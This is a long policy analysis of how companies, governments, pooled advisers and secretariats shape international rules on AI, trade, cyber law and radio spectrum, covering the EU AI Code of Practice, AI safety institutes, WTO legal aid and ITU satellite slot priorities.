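### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the best-documented case of companies helping to write AI rules that apply to them. The AI Act sets broad duties for providers of general-purpose models, and the Code details how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

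The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which began in September 2024. The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists having no financial interests among the criteria for choosing them. The experts led four working groups and took written comments after each draft. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336. By the end, more than 1,400 people had taken part, and the drafters had received over 1,600 submissions and held 40 workshops.

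Companies therefore did not draft the Code, but they had more chances than others to speak to those who did. Because the Code was mainly addressed to providers, the European Commission invited them to workshops with the chairs in every drafting round, as well as to the plenary. If speaking time were shared equally, each person in a two-hour plenary of 1,000 would have about seven seconds, while each provider in a two-hour workshop of 15 would have eight minutes. The Commission promised to share minutes of the workshops with all participants so that others could see what the companies had argued, though only afterwards.

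### What changed between drafts

The Commission published the third draft in March 2025 and described its structure as "more streamlined". The second draft had required providers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft made this assessment optional, a change that attracted particular criticism. The final Code lists four risks that these providers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other risks, but they have more discretion over which ones they identify.

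The final Code also requires independent evaluation of the most capable models. A provider can skip it if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if the provider searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. Both exceptions depend largely on facts that the provider reports about itself.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, used interviews and lobbying papers to investigate the drafting of the EU's AI Code of Practice. They concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules (Euronews, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Euronews (2025) later reported that the groups also planned a complaint to the European Ombudsman, alleging that consultancies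 hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) made a similar criticism on behalf of authors, whose work the Code's copyright chapter affects. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process.

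This evidence shows that companies asked for weaker rules and had good access to the people writing them. There is less evidence that the access caused the changes. Defenders of the Code can point to the independent chairs and the hundreds of submissions from other groups. They can also argue that discrimination usually arises when someone uses a model for a particular purpose, such as sorting job applications, and that the AI Act has separate rules for such uses.

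Private information is a poor explanation for the change on discrimination. Officials do not need a company's test results to decide whether discrimination matters, so if companies brought about that change, they did it by lobbying or through market power. Private information better explains the exceptions to outside evaluation, because only providers know how similar two of their models are.

The companies' market power probably affected the whole text. A voluntary code would have been nearly useless if the main companies refused to sign it, so the drafters had to write something those companies would accept. The US Mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. The text was due in May 2025 but came out on 10 July. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that technology businesses were pressing at the time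 for a delay in enforcing the Act itself, which the Commission refused.

EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reported on the first signatories in August 2025, which also included OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the first list. Meta's refusal suggests that the companies did not get everything they wanted, but most of them signed within weeks, so the text cannot have been very burdensome for them.

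### Who sits on the standards committees

Companies shape technical standards more directly, because their employees often write the text. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. World Trade Organization rules also require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A voluntary standard can therefore end up in the law of a country that sent nobody to the committee that wrote it.

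The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Their joint committee on AI has a Danish secretariat, and its first chair came from a German engineering association. In early 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. The committee missed its deadline, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls a key factor in the postponement of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The postponement suited companies that wanted more time, but that does not prove they caused it.

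The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly run the main international committee on AI standards. National standards bodies have one vote each, and most of the experts they send are paid by their employers to take part. The American standards institute runs the committee's secretariat, but the first meeting took place in Beijing in 2018, and the first chair worked for the Chinese company Huawei. His job is a sign that Huawei invested in the work, but because chairs are supposed to be neutral, it does not establish that the standards favour China.

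China is more visible at the ITU. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reported from the ITU's July summit in Geneva that the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is leading a project to turn an ITU standard for testing AI models into a shared testing system. A new group on embodied AI, which covers robots, has Chinese leaders and will meet next in Hangzhou. Another group, on verifying the identity of AI agents, has a wider set of backers, including Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales and the French and Korean governments.

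Arnaud Taddei, who works for the American company Broadcom and chairs the ITU's security study group, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. Of his Chinese colleagues he said, "they have planned it, they have organized themselves". China has deliberately built up procedural expertise by having its companies and institutes attend year after year and take on the organising work. This gives it a good chance of influencing how other countries measure AI models. But ITU standards are voluntary, and the leading American companies can keep using their own tests, so China's influence may matter most in countries that buy Chinese systems or have no tests of their own.

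Companies also sit on the ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission, which launched at the same summit with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. The commission cannot make rules. An open letter criticised the absence of campaigners and academics.

### Why governments listen to companies anyway

Rules written without companies' help can be impossible to follow. Suppose officials want to know who is using a powerful model, and draft a clause requiring its developer to keep a register of all users. The developer can do this if people use the model through its website, but not if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because anyone can then copy the model and run it on their own computer. An engineer from any AI company would quickly notice the problem. If the clause stays in, companies may withdraw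 the product or ignore the rule, and regulators then find it harder to enforce other rules.

As at the IETF, officials can also learn from arguments between rival companies. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, so some of the Code's duties would have affected it differently from a company that keeps its models private. If one developer says a safeguard is impossible but a rival already uses it, officials know to doubt the first developer's claim. Companies also do not always side with richer countries. Mobile operators, for example, supported the Arab and African proposal on 700 MHz.

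Rivalry between companies does not help officials when every company would gain from a weaker clause. Chesterman writes that technology companies have increasingly accepted regulation in theory while opposing any specific proposal. When a company says that something cannot be done, officials therefore have to work out whether it is impossible or only expensive. They need staff who can read the company's test records to do this.

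### Governments that hire their own testers

Britain has gone furthest in building that ability. Its AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, tests models from leading companies before release and advises ministers. It describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security, with more than 100 technical staff. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use its free testing software, Inspect. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute.

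The institute still has to compete with the companies for staff. *Expression of Interest*, one of its job adverts, puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. That is high for the British civil service, but senior engineers at frontier companies can earn several times the upper figure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge that the institute has recruited top technical people despite the lower pay. Some probably come because they care about the work. The institute also has to keep them, and its former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, is among those who have left.

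The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is much weaker, although most of the frontier companies are American. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. If each employee costs $250,000 including overheads, that pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. The center's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the center has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political interference with the findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more money. In June, a House committee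 advanced a bill to put the center into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Public bodies also depend on companies for tools. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October the American center gained a test, built by the company Scale AI, of the risks AI models pose in chemistry. Meta had bought a 49% stake in Scale the year before. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits probably cost the companies much less than that to provide. They will give the lab's managers a strong reason to stay on good terms with two of the companies whose models pose the risks it studies, though this does not show that the lab will be biased.

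### Seventeen days without early access

The British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to hold back new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation as "Because they're American companies". Anthropic restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

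The White House reversed its position 17 days later. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the reversal as a softening of the American stance on international work on AI safety.

The British institute had the same experts throughout, but their skill did not keep the access open. The outcome depended on which government had authority over the companies, much as the size of the American market had settled the argument over telephone charges in the 1990s. A government's position in a negotiation can also weaken quickly if its knowledge depends on someone else's permission. If a summit had been held in late September, Britain could not have checked the newest American models for itself.

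Access does not answer every question, because the companies do not know some of the answers either. In November the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If a treaty set limits on future models, neither side could say for sure what safeguards those models would need. The negotiators would then have to make a political decision about who bears the risk of being wrong.

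### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 two companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, says six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed subject and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

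This is an improvement for anyone who would otherwise have to rely on the company's word. An evaluator who sees internal test results can notice if the company publishes only the good ones. The redactions are partly reasonable, since a full account of how a model helped with a cyber attack could be useful to attackers.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because bank examiners work for and report to a government, and a bank cannot refuse them. METR has no legal powers. Its readers see only what is left after redaction, so a diplomat cannot judge whether a missing figure would have changed the argument. A report is also of little use to delegates if it arrives a week after they adopt a text.

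People without inside access can at least track what companies publish. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes in frontier developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Its author compared 710 entries, using Anthropic's model Claude for the first pass and then settling every disputed entry. A small ministry could manage this work with patience and a well-written coding guide, although even this inexpensive check on frontier companies used a product made by one of them.

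### Countries without an institute

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bodies like the British institute in ten other countries, including France and Japan. By their count, more than 180 of the UN's 193 members have none, although the Commission's AI Office does some of the same work for the whole EU. When governments launched a network of such institutes in November 2024, Kenya was the only African member, and none came from Latin America.

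Some results reach other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes a report on trends in frontier AI, and anyone can download Inspect. But the institute says that it informs policymakers in Britain and "allied governments", so much of what it learns before a model's release probably goes to a small group of countries. It has little choice, because companies share unreleased models on condition of confidentiality. The American center has stopped publishing, and *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many details of Washington's arrangements with the companies are also confidential.

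This could affect the next negotiations. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on AI safety in 2027, when Britain holds its presidency. Most countries are not members, and many members have no AI safety institute. Members without one would be judging a text on the dangers of frontier models using evidence from the companies or from Britain, which has its own view of what the text should contain.

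A government with a few engineers could run Inspect on any model sold in the country. It could examine a model with public weights much more closely, because no company can cut off access to a copy the government has already downloaded. Many small states could afford £1 million a year in salaries for ten testers on £100,000 each, but a company that earns almost nothing in a country has little reason to let its government test a model before release.

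## Common positions, shared advisers and training

A state that cannot afford enough specialists can share them with its neighbours, borrow them from a donor or train the officials it already has. Governments have done all three for years. Most of the evidence on the results consists of counts of meetings attended, legal opinions written or speeches made, and very little of it shows whether proposals were included in an agreed text.

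### How African states prepare for radio conferences

A common position is a text that a group of states agrees on before a conference and then defends together. In Africa, the 52 members of the African Telecommunications Union (ATU) prepare for radio conferences this way. Slides that the ATU presented in Geneva in December 2025 describe its procedure for the 2027 conference. The ATU has divided the agenda among seven working groups and named coordinators for individual items. The groups make recommendations to African preparatory meetings, which are the basis for the region's preliminary views (African Telecommunications Union, 2021). The last of the four meetings will take place after the ITU finishes its own preparatory report, so members can adjust their positions to the final options.

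A country whose only two spectrum engineers are satellite specialists can therefore contribute on satellites and rely on other members for radar.

The meetings adopt a common position if at least 15 of the 52 members support it and fewer than eight object. A position with fewer than 15 supporters can still pass if nobody objects. Most members can therefore stay silent while a position passes, and eight can block one that the other 44 want. The rule suits a region where many governments have no view on many items, but some governments might be silent because their ministries have not read the draft.

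African countries have prepared better since 2012, when most of them had no position on most of the agenda. According to ITU's *WRC-19: Representing Africa*, the region had preliminary common positions on about 87% of the issues a few months before the 2019 conference. Before the 2023 conference, West African states also held their own round of preparation, in which their regional bloc, ECOWAS, considered 129 proposals and adopted a position on every agenda item.

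The positions for 2027 vary in detail. On satellites that connect directly to ordinary phones, the ATU specifies which devices the power limits must protect, including old 2G handsets, and wants to keep three methods of calculating the limits open until engineers have studied them further. On item 1.10, it supports satellite power limits but gives no figures. If the draft still contained two figures in brackets, a delegate relying on that position would know that Africa wanted protection, but not which figure to accept. The 2027 meeting could still settle the figures.

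Companies also contribute. In 2016 the GSMA, the trade body of mobile operators, hosted a workshop on preparing for the 2019 conference, according to ITWeb Africa's *Africa regroups to assert position on spectrum allocation*. The GSMA's staff said preparation was costly and slow and involved few Africans outside government. An Ericsson manager said equipment makers wanted to contribute to the ATU's meetings. A GSMA manager credited vocal African governments with winning an extra 587 MHz for mobile services at the 2015 conference. This is better evidence of success than a count of positions, but the GSMA welcomed the result because its own members wanted the spectrum.

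A common position can also lead dozens of governments to adopt a company's preference at once. The ATU wants any satellite firm that serves phones directly to have an agreement with a licensed mobile operator in each country. Regulators have their own reason to want this, because it keeps the service under national control, but it also protects the operators.

### When members want different things

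Pooled expertise, meaning specialists whose work several states share, disadvantages some members more than others when their interests differ. Suppose 20 coastal states would each gain 3 units from a clause, seven landlocked states would each lose 4 and object, and the other 25 members are indifferent. Under the ATU's rule, the clause becomes a common position, with a net gain of 60 − 28 = 32. The seven must then either let their region argue for it or oppose it openly and weaken the group. If an eighth landlocked state would also lose 4 and objects, the position fails, although the net gain would still be 60 − 32 = 28.

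States can reduce the conflict by agreeing on a method and letting each state decide whether to use it. The African Telecommunications Union (ATU) took this approach to mobile networks at 4,800–4,990 MHz in its *ATU Organization of Work for RA/WRC-23 Preparations and Common Positions* (2023). Members backed one method for protecting aircraft and ships in international areas. The ATU then asked them to consider adding their own names to the footnote in the Radio Regulations that opens the band to mobile networks. This approach works when most of the effects stay inside each country, but it works less well for television frequencies, where one country's choice can interfere with its neighbour's broadcasts.

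Even a common position that asks for little does not attract every government. In the African Telecommunications Union's *Proposals for the Work of the Conference* (2026), the two African proposals for the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference asked for no change to the ITU's Constitution and Convention. By March, eight months before the conference, 21 governments, or 40% of the union's members, had endorsed them. More may have joined later. Listing the governments that endorse an "African" proposal helps other delegations judge how much support it has. The union's *African Common Proposals for the work of the Assembly* (2024), prepared for a conference on technical standards, also names a contact person for each proposal.

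### The African Union's position on cyber law

The African Union (AU) has pooled legal expertise in a similar way. In January 2024 its Peace and Security Council adopted a common position on how international law applies in cyberspace. The AU's commission of international lawyers drafted the text, which gave governments without a specialist in the field a reasoned position that their delegates could cite in New York.

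The common African position holds that a state breaks international law whenever it enters computer systems on another state's territory without permission, even if it causes no damage. Several Western governments think an intrusion must have more serious effects to break the law, and Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that an intrusion can break. The African view suits countries that are targeted by such operations more often than they carry them out. It suits an African government less if its own intelligence service wants to break into foreign networks, and that government now has to accept a text that 55 states share.

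The UN's later reports have not adopted the African rule on intrusions that cause no damage. The reports required consensus, and better legal drafting could not remove the objections of states that carry out such intrusions. The African position may matter more over time, because lawyers will cite it when they argue about what states accept as law.

### Advisers on loan to small island states

Small island states use outside advisers more than most other countries. Klöck and Castro quote the political scientist François Gemenne, who calls some of these advisers "mercenary negotiators" because they may work for different countries at different meetings. Think tanks and campaign groups often support a whole coalition rather than one country, and the country chairing the coalition then registers them on its own national list of delegates.

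Some help is simple. Earth Law Center's *Small Island Developing States at International Climate Conferences* describes how a Vermont Law School class attended negotiations and took notes for Palau at the 2022 climate conference. When meetings overlap, a student can report what happened in a room that no Palauan official could reach, but can't speak for Palau or accept a compromise there.

Borrowed advisers also take what they have learned with them when they leave. An adviser who worked for another delegation last year may know what that delegation would have accepted, which helps the new client but is a risk for the old one. According to research cited by Klöck and Castro, Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands instead spent heavily to send the same negotiators and support staff to every session.

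The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) offers the best evidence that pooled expertise can change a negotiated text. It has no fixed budget, permanent secretariat or formal charter, yet it helped to shape the 1.5°C target in the Paris Agreement (Wilkinson and Gmeiner, 2025, *Why small, climate-vulnerable island states punch well above their weight*). *The Paris Agreement and climate change negotiations* (Ourbak and Magnan, 2017) attributes this influence to a shared message, the involvement of political leaders, and talented negotiators and advisers.

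It is hard to tell how much of this was due to expertise. Small islands also had a moral claim that other delegations found hard to dismiss, and Weiler's results from Cancun suggest that such claims help. The target was also easier to concede than money, because the agreement only commits countries to pursue efforts towards it. Still, the AOSIS case shows that poor states can get new wording into a treaty if they keep asking for the same thing over many years.

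### A law office for poorer trading nations

The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets members bring legal complaints against each other, and independent panels rule on them. Since 2001 the Advisory Centre on WTO Law (ACWL) in Geneva has worked as a law office for poorer WTO members. According to ACWL's *Members*, 46 developing countries have joined the centre, and 43 least developed countries can use it without joining. Twelve developed countries have provided most of its funding and may not use its services.

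The centre gives the least developed countries free legal advice and training, but charges for help with a dispute. ACWL's *Organisational Structure* sets out the hourly fees, which depend on a country's share of world trade and its income. The centre also caps the hours it normally charges for. For a least developed country, the caps on fees imply 147 hours for consultations and 444 hours for a panel, or 591 hours in all. The last column of the table applies those hours to every group.

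| Group | Examples | Fee per hour (Swiss francs) | Fee for 591 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least developed | Malawi, Nepal | 40 | 23,640 |
| Category C | Kenya, Samoa | 162 | 95,742 |
| Category B | India, Indonesia | 243 | 143,613 |
| Category A | Hong Kong, United Arab Emirates | 324 | 191,484 |

ACWL (2026) reports that the centre gave 201 legal opinions in 2025, compared with 228 in 2024 and 180 in 2023, and has helped in 74 disputes, about a fifth of all those brought since it opened. It has also trained 70 lawyers from 37 countries by having them work in its office. Its *Technical Expertise Fund*, funded by Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway, covers part of the cost of hiring scientists and engineers for cases that depend on factual evidence, such as disputes over food safety.

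The poorest countries use this advice least. Only eight least developed countries asked for it in 2025, fewer than a fifth of those entitled to it, while most of the developing-country members did. The advice is free for the poorest countries, so price cannot be the reason. Some may have few trade disputes, and others may have nobody in the ministry who would notice that a foreign regulation raises a legal question. Shared advisers are therefore most useful to a government that already has at least one person who knows what to ask.

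### Whether legal capacity changes results

*Legal Capacity and Dispute Settlement* (Busch 2007) summarises a survey of WTO members' delegations that Busch ran with Eric Reinhardt and Gregory Shaffer. They asked what gives the most powerful members their advantage in disputes. Of those who answered, 88% pointed to legal capacity, meaning skilled and experienced officials, money for litigation and support from companies, while 48% pointed to sources of market power, such as the ability to retaliate or apply political pressure. These are opinions, and a government may find it easier to admit that it lacks lawyers than that it fears a trading partner.

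In *Does legal capacity matter?*, Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer (2009) also used the answers to build an index of each member's legal capacity. They report that income per person and the number of delegates in Geneva are both poor measures of legal capacity, because neither correlated strongly with the index. Studies that use delegation size to measure expertise may therefore miss much of the effect of expertise.

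An earlier paper with the same main title, *Does Legal Capacity Matter?* (Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer, 2008), tests the index against governments' behaviour in 1,321 antidumping investigations between 1995 and 2005. In these investigations, governments considered extra duties on imports they believed were sold at unfairly low prices. Countries with more legal capacity were more likely to challenge these actions at the WTO, and their firms were less likely to be investigated. The second finding suggests that good lawyers can improve a country's position without bringing a case, because other governments expect a challenge and choose easier targets.

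Guzman and Simmons (2005), in *Power Plays and Capacity Constraints*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at which countries poor states file complaints against. Their data support the prediction that poor states, short of lawyers and money, save their few complaints for rich countries with large markets, where a win is worth most. The data do not support the alternative prediction that poor states avoid suing powerful ones for fear of retaliation.

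This is stronger evidence that expertise helps than any of the climate studies provide, but it concerns disputes under existing rules. A small state with a good lawyer can threaten to take a rich one before a WTO panel. The same lawyer gives it less leverage when a state breaks a cyber security norm or a promise in a UN resolution on AI, because there is no comparable court to hear the complaint. The nearest equivalent among the digital cases is ICANN's independent review, which Amazon used to revive its application.

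The centre has also given poorer countries legal help in negotiations. Christian Vidal-León's case study in *The Advisory Centre on WTO Law* (2021), a collection of articles, describes its work in the talks on fisheries subsidies. Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid in negotiations than in trade disputes, which usually have one country on each side. In a negotiation, dozens of the centre's clients may want different things from the same treaty clause. The centre can explain to all of them what the clause means, but it could hardly draft competing versions for India and Kenya.

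### Fellowships and travel money

Other schemes pay for a state's own officials to attend negotiations and get training. The best-known in cyber diplomacy is the Women in Cyber fellowship. Donor governments pay, and GFCE, an international forum for cyber training, arranges the travel. According to GFCE's *Women in International Security and Cyberspace Fellowship*, the scheme has supported more than 120 women from 55 small, developing and underrepresented states. UNIDIR trained 40 fellows for four days just before the working group's last session in July 2025 (UNIDIR, 2025).

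The fellowship's organisers mainly measure how often women speak. At the February 2020 session of the first working group, women made 42% of all statements, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Women and International Security in Cyberspace Fellowship*. Fellows made 15% of the women's statements, or about 6% of the total. If men from the same delegations had spoken instead of the fellows, the women's share would have been about 36%.

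None of these figures shows whether a fellow changed the text. A researcher could check this with Häge's method of following requested changes from draft to draft, because the UN publishes drafts and many delegations publish their statements. The researcher would also have to compare fellows' delegations with those of similar states that had no fellows, since India's portal made progress without depending on any fellowship.

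IIED's training for climate negotiators from the least developed countries comes a little closer to showing an effect on negotiated texts. *Emerging LDC climate negotiators shape international positions* (2025) reports that 13 early-career negotiators took part in talks in 2024, some as leads on carbon markets or technology. A couple of them drafted their ministers' statements or briefed their ministers. Writing a minister's speech gives negotiators drafting experience, but it doesn't show that they influenced an agreed text, and IIED is assessing its own programme.

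Independent assessments of programmes that support negotiators have long been rare. *Supporting International Climate Negotiators*, a 2013 working paper from the development network CDKN, found very little analysis of how such programmes performed. CDKN based its own lessons on 15 projects it chose from more than 40. It argued that one-off achievements count, but that projects should aim to leave lasting skills.

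Fellowships are less useful when the work continues all year. Since 2007, ICANN has run one that pays for newcomers, mostly from poorer regions, to attend its meetings. A fellow can learn in a week how the Governmental Advisory Committee works, but it would take someone who had been reading the file for months to catch a mistake like the one Peru made in Durban about the list of protected names.

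Money for travel and training can also run out. The UN climate secretariat has a trust fund that pays for two delegates per country, but in 2016 Climate Home News reported that a cash shortage threatened it. In 2025 a liquidity crisis at the WTO affected its training for poorer members. The Women in Cyber fellowship began with five donor governments, and the United States and Germany joined later. A more recent list of donors, from the Berlin think tank interface, no longer includes the United States.

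Klöck and colleagues also suggest shortening the agenda so that a small delegation can follow it. This would cost donors nothing and help every small state at once. But governments would have to agree on which items to drop, and they might start with the one a small state came to discuss.

### Whose side an adviser is on

A donor that pays for another government's adviser often has its own interests in the same talks. For example, Britain's aid department paid for legal and technical help for climate negotiators from poor countries through a programme that CDKN ran from 2011, while British officials were negotiating at the same conferences. Even an honest adviser might spend more time on subjects that the donor cares about.

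The WTO advisory centre has the most developed safeguards against donor influence. Its donors put much of their money into an endowment, so they cannot withdraw it after an opinion they dislike. They nominate only two of the six members of the board, who promise not to take instructions from any government. Britain's National Audit Office checks the accounts. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, wants similar independence from donors for a planned centre on disputes between states and foreign investors. The draft financing rules still allow voluntary contributions, alongside fees and members' payments.

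The Women in Cyber fellowship has fewer formal barriers, because donor governments pay for travel directly and run some of the workshops. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States have all sponsored it, and all five argued at some stage against India's cyber portal or for keeping it out of the agreed next steps. Samoa, which had a fellow in 2020, also argued against the portal. But the African Group pressed for a UN travel fund that several sponsors opposed, although African diplomats had also held fellowships. Both cases are weak evidence of whether the fellowship affects governments' positions, because fellows do not decide policy and Samoa may simply have agreed that existing websites were enough.

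A state can protect itself by asking advisers who pays them, using advisers with different funders, and keeping the final decision with its own officials. That last step depends on having an official who can tell good advice from bad.

### Capacity-building for AI talks

AI schemes have grown quickly since 2025, but few of them train negotiators. In *From an AI Revolution to Resolution*, a 2025 post for the UN University, Kumar distinguishes gaps in infrastructure, public understanding, science and policymakers' knowledge. Kumar considers the last the most important, because officials decide how to close the others. The UN's advisory body had proposed a network of training centres that would include courses for public officials. Kumar teaches one such course, on evaluating digital policy, through the ITU's online academy, so the post partly promotes Kumar's own work.

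UNIDIR has adapted the cyber model to create a Women in AI Fellowship. In 2026 more than 200 people from 100 countries applied, and UNIDIR describes participants' feedback as "overwhelmingly positive". The number of applications shows strong demand for training, but the feedback does not measure what participants later achieved in negotiations.

Regional policy may do more for countries that have no AI policy of their own. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024, and Okolo and Raji describe how dozens of African experts contributed to it. The strategy shares some language with the EU's AI Act but sorts risks differently, with separate categories for environmental harm and for threats to African values. A delegate from one of the roughly 40 African countries without a national strategy can start from it. It covers development more than treaty drafting, so it would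 not have settled whether that delegate should accept "non-prescriptive" in the resolution on the UN's scientific panel.

Large funds have made less progress than courses, as the negotiations over the Global Digital Compact showed. Legal help for a single negotiation would be much cheaper than a large fund. At the WTO advisory centre's highest rate, 200 hours of a lawyer's time would cost about 65,000 Swiss francs, or 6,500 each if ten states shared the bill.

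### AI systems as assistants

Small delegations could also use AI systems to read and draft documents. Nobody seems to have published a careful study of a delegation doing this in digital negotiations, so its effect on outcomes is unknown. The closest documented example is probably *Silent Revision*, which compared companies' safety frameworks with the help of AI models.

A model could clearly help where delegates have too many documents to read, as in the UN's second cyber working group. If a model picked out the 40 passages that affected one country, and the delegate spent 15 minutes checking each, the work would take ten hours instead of almost seven weeks. A model can also translate, which would help French- or Portuguese-speaking officials in drafting groups that work only in English. Ordinary software already finds every changed word between two drafts, so a model is most useful for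 explaining what a change does.

An AI model's advice is weaker on facts that nobody has published. A model might explain the general physics of interference accurately and still be wrong about one country because the ministry never put its records of ground links online. It also cannot report on an informal meeting that produced no document.

Confidentiality is another problem. An official who asks a commercial AI system how far to retreat from a position reveals that position to a foreign company, unless the ministry runs a model with public weights on its own computers. In talks about AI, the rules being negotiated may also apply to that company.

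Rich delegations have the same AI tools. They have less unread material, so AI should help them less with reading, but they could use it to write more proposals. The ATU already attributes slow progress on future mobile frequencies partly to the high number of papers the working party receives. If AI makes those papers easier to write, small delegations may need it just to keep up.

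## Secretariats and scientific panels

An international organisation's secretariat serves all its members, so rich and poor states already share some specialists. The secretariat's engineers do not work for a satellite company or a national government, so in principle they can give a small state the independent advice it could not afford on its own. Governments have also backed scientific panels on AI, which review the research once and publish the result for everyone. The clearest evidence on whether shared staff can replace a state's own experts comes from satellite broadcasting, where the results can be counted.

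### How reserved satellite slots became useless

Broadcasting satellites orbit about 36,000 km above the equator, where they match the Earth's rotation and so appear to stay still in the sky. Satellites that use the same frequencies must be kept some distance apart, so space is limited. In 1977 ITU members drew up a plan for Region 1 and Region 3 (most of Asia and the Pacific) that reserved a position in this orbit, a set of channels and a beam for each country. The Southern African Development Community (SADC, 2024), a bloc of 16 states, explains that the plan was meant to guarantee fair access, including for countries that could not yet afford a satellite.

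A reserved slot is useful only if other satellites do not interfere with signals from it. When a government wants to add a satellite, the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau, the part of the secretariat that handles radio, works out which slots would be affected and contacts the countries that hold them. Under several of the rules, a country that did not reply in time was treated as having agreed. The 2015 radio conference softened this principle but did not remove it. According to ITU's *Report by the Radio Regulations Board to WRC-23* (2023), the governments that raised the problem blamed most missed replies on a lack of staff and regulatory expertise. The Bureau also had trouble reaching some ministries because their email addresses or fax numbers were out of date.

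Many of these countries lost protection for their slots because nobody answered a letter, not because they lost a vote or a bargain. This is one of the most direct effects of an expertise gap in any of the digital negotiations. The gap cannot be the whole explanation, though. ITU's *Implementation of Resolution 559 [COM5/3] (WRC-19)* (2020) lists Austria, Belgium and Denmark among the countries with badly damaged slots, and they may simply not have needed theirs.

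Engineers express the damage as a protection margin in decibels. At 0 dB, interference is exactly at the level the plan tolerates. If the margin M is negative, interference exceeds that level by a factor of

excess = 10^(−M ÷ 10)

A margin of −10 dB means that interference is ten times the tolerable level. *WRC-19 Decisions on Agenda item 1.4* (Pham Viet, 2020) gives the Bureau's figures for 30 African countries. Uganda's margins ran from −21.4 to −22.1 dB, meaning that interference was roughly 140 to 160 times the tolerable level, so its slot was unusable in practice.

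### A one-time chance to replace them

The 2019 radio conference opened stretches of the orbit that had been off limits to broadcasting satellites in these regions. Normally, the governments that filed first would have had the best claim to them, and those would probably have been the ones with the most satellite engineers. ITU's *Resolution 559 (WRC-19)* (2019) instead gave priority to countries that had no other broadcasting satellite filings of their own in these bands and whose slots had at least half of their margins at −10 dB or worse. The Bureau identified 55 such countries, 31 of them in Africa.

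In these bands, the Bureau examines requests in the order it receives them, and later applicants have to accommodate earlier ones. The 55 countries could file from 23 March to 21 May 2020, and the Bureau recorded all their requests as received on 21 May. It recorded everyone else's requests for the newly opened positions as received on 22 May, even if they had arrived months before. The one-day difference gave small ministries priority over governments with far more experience of satellite filings.

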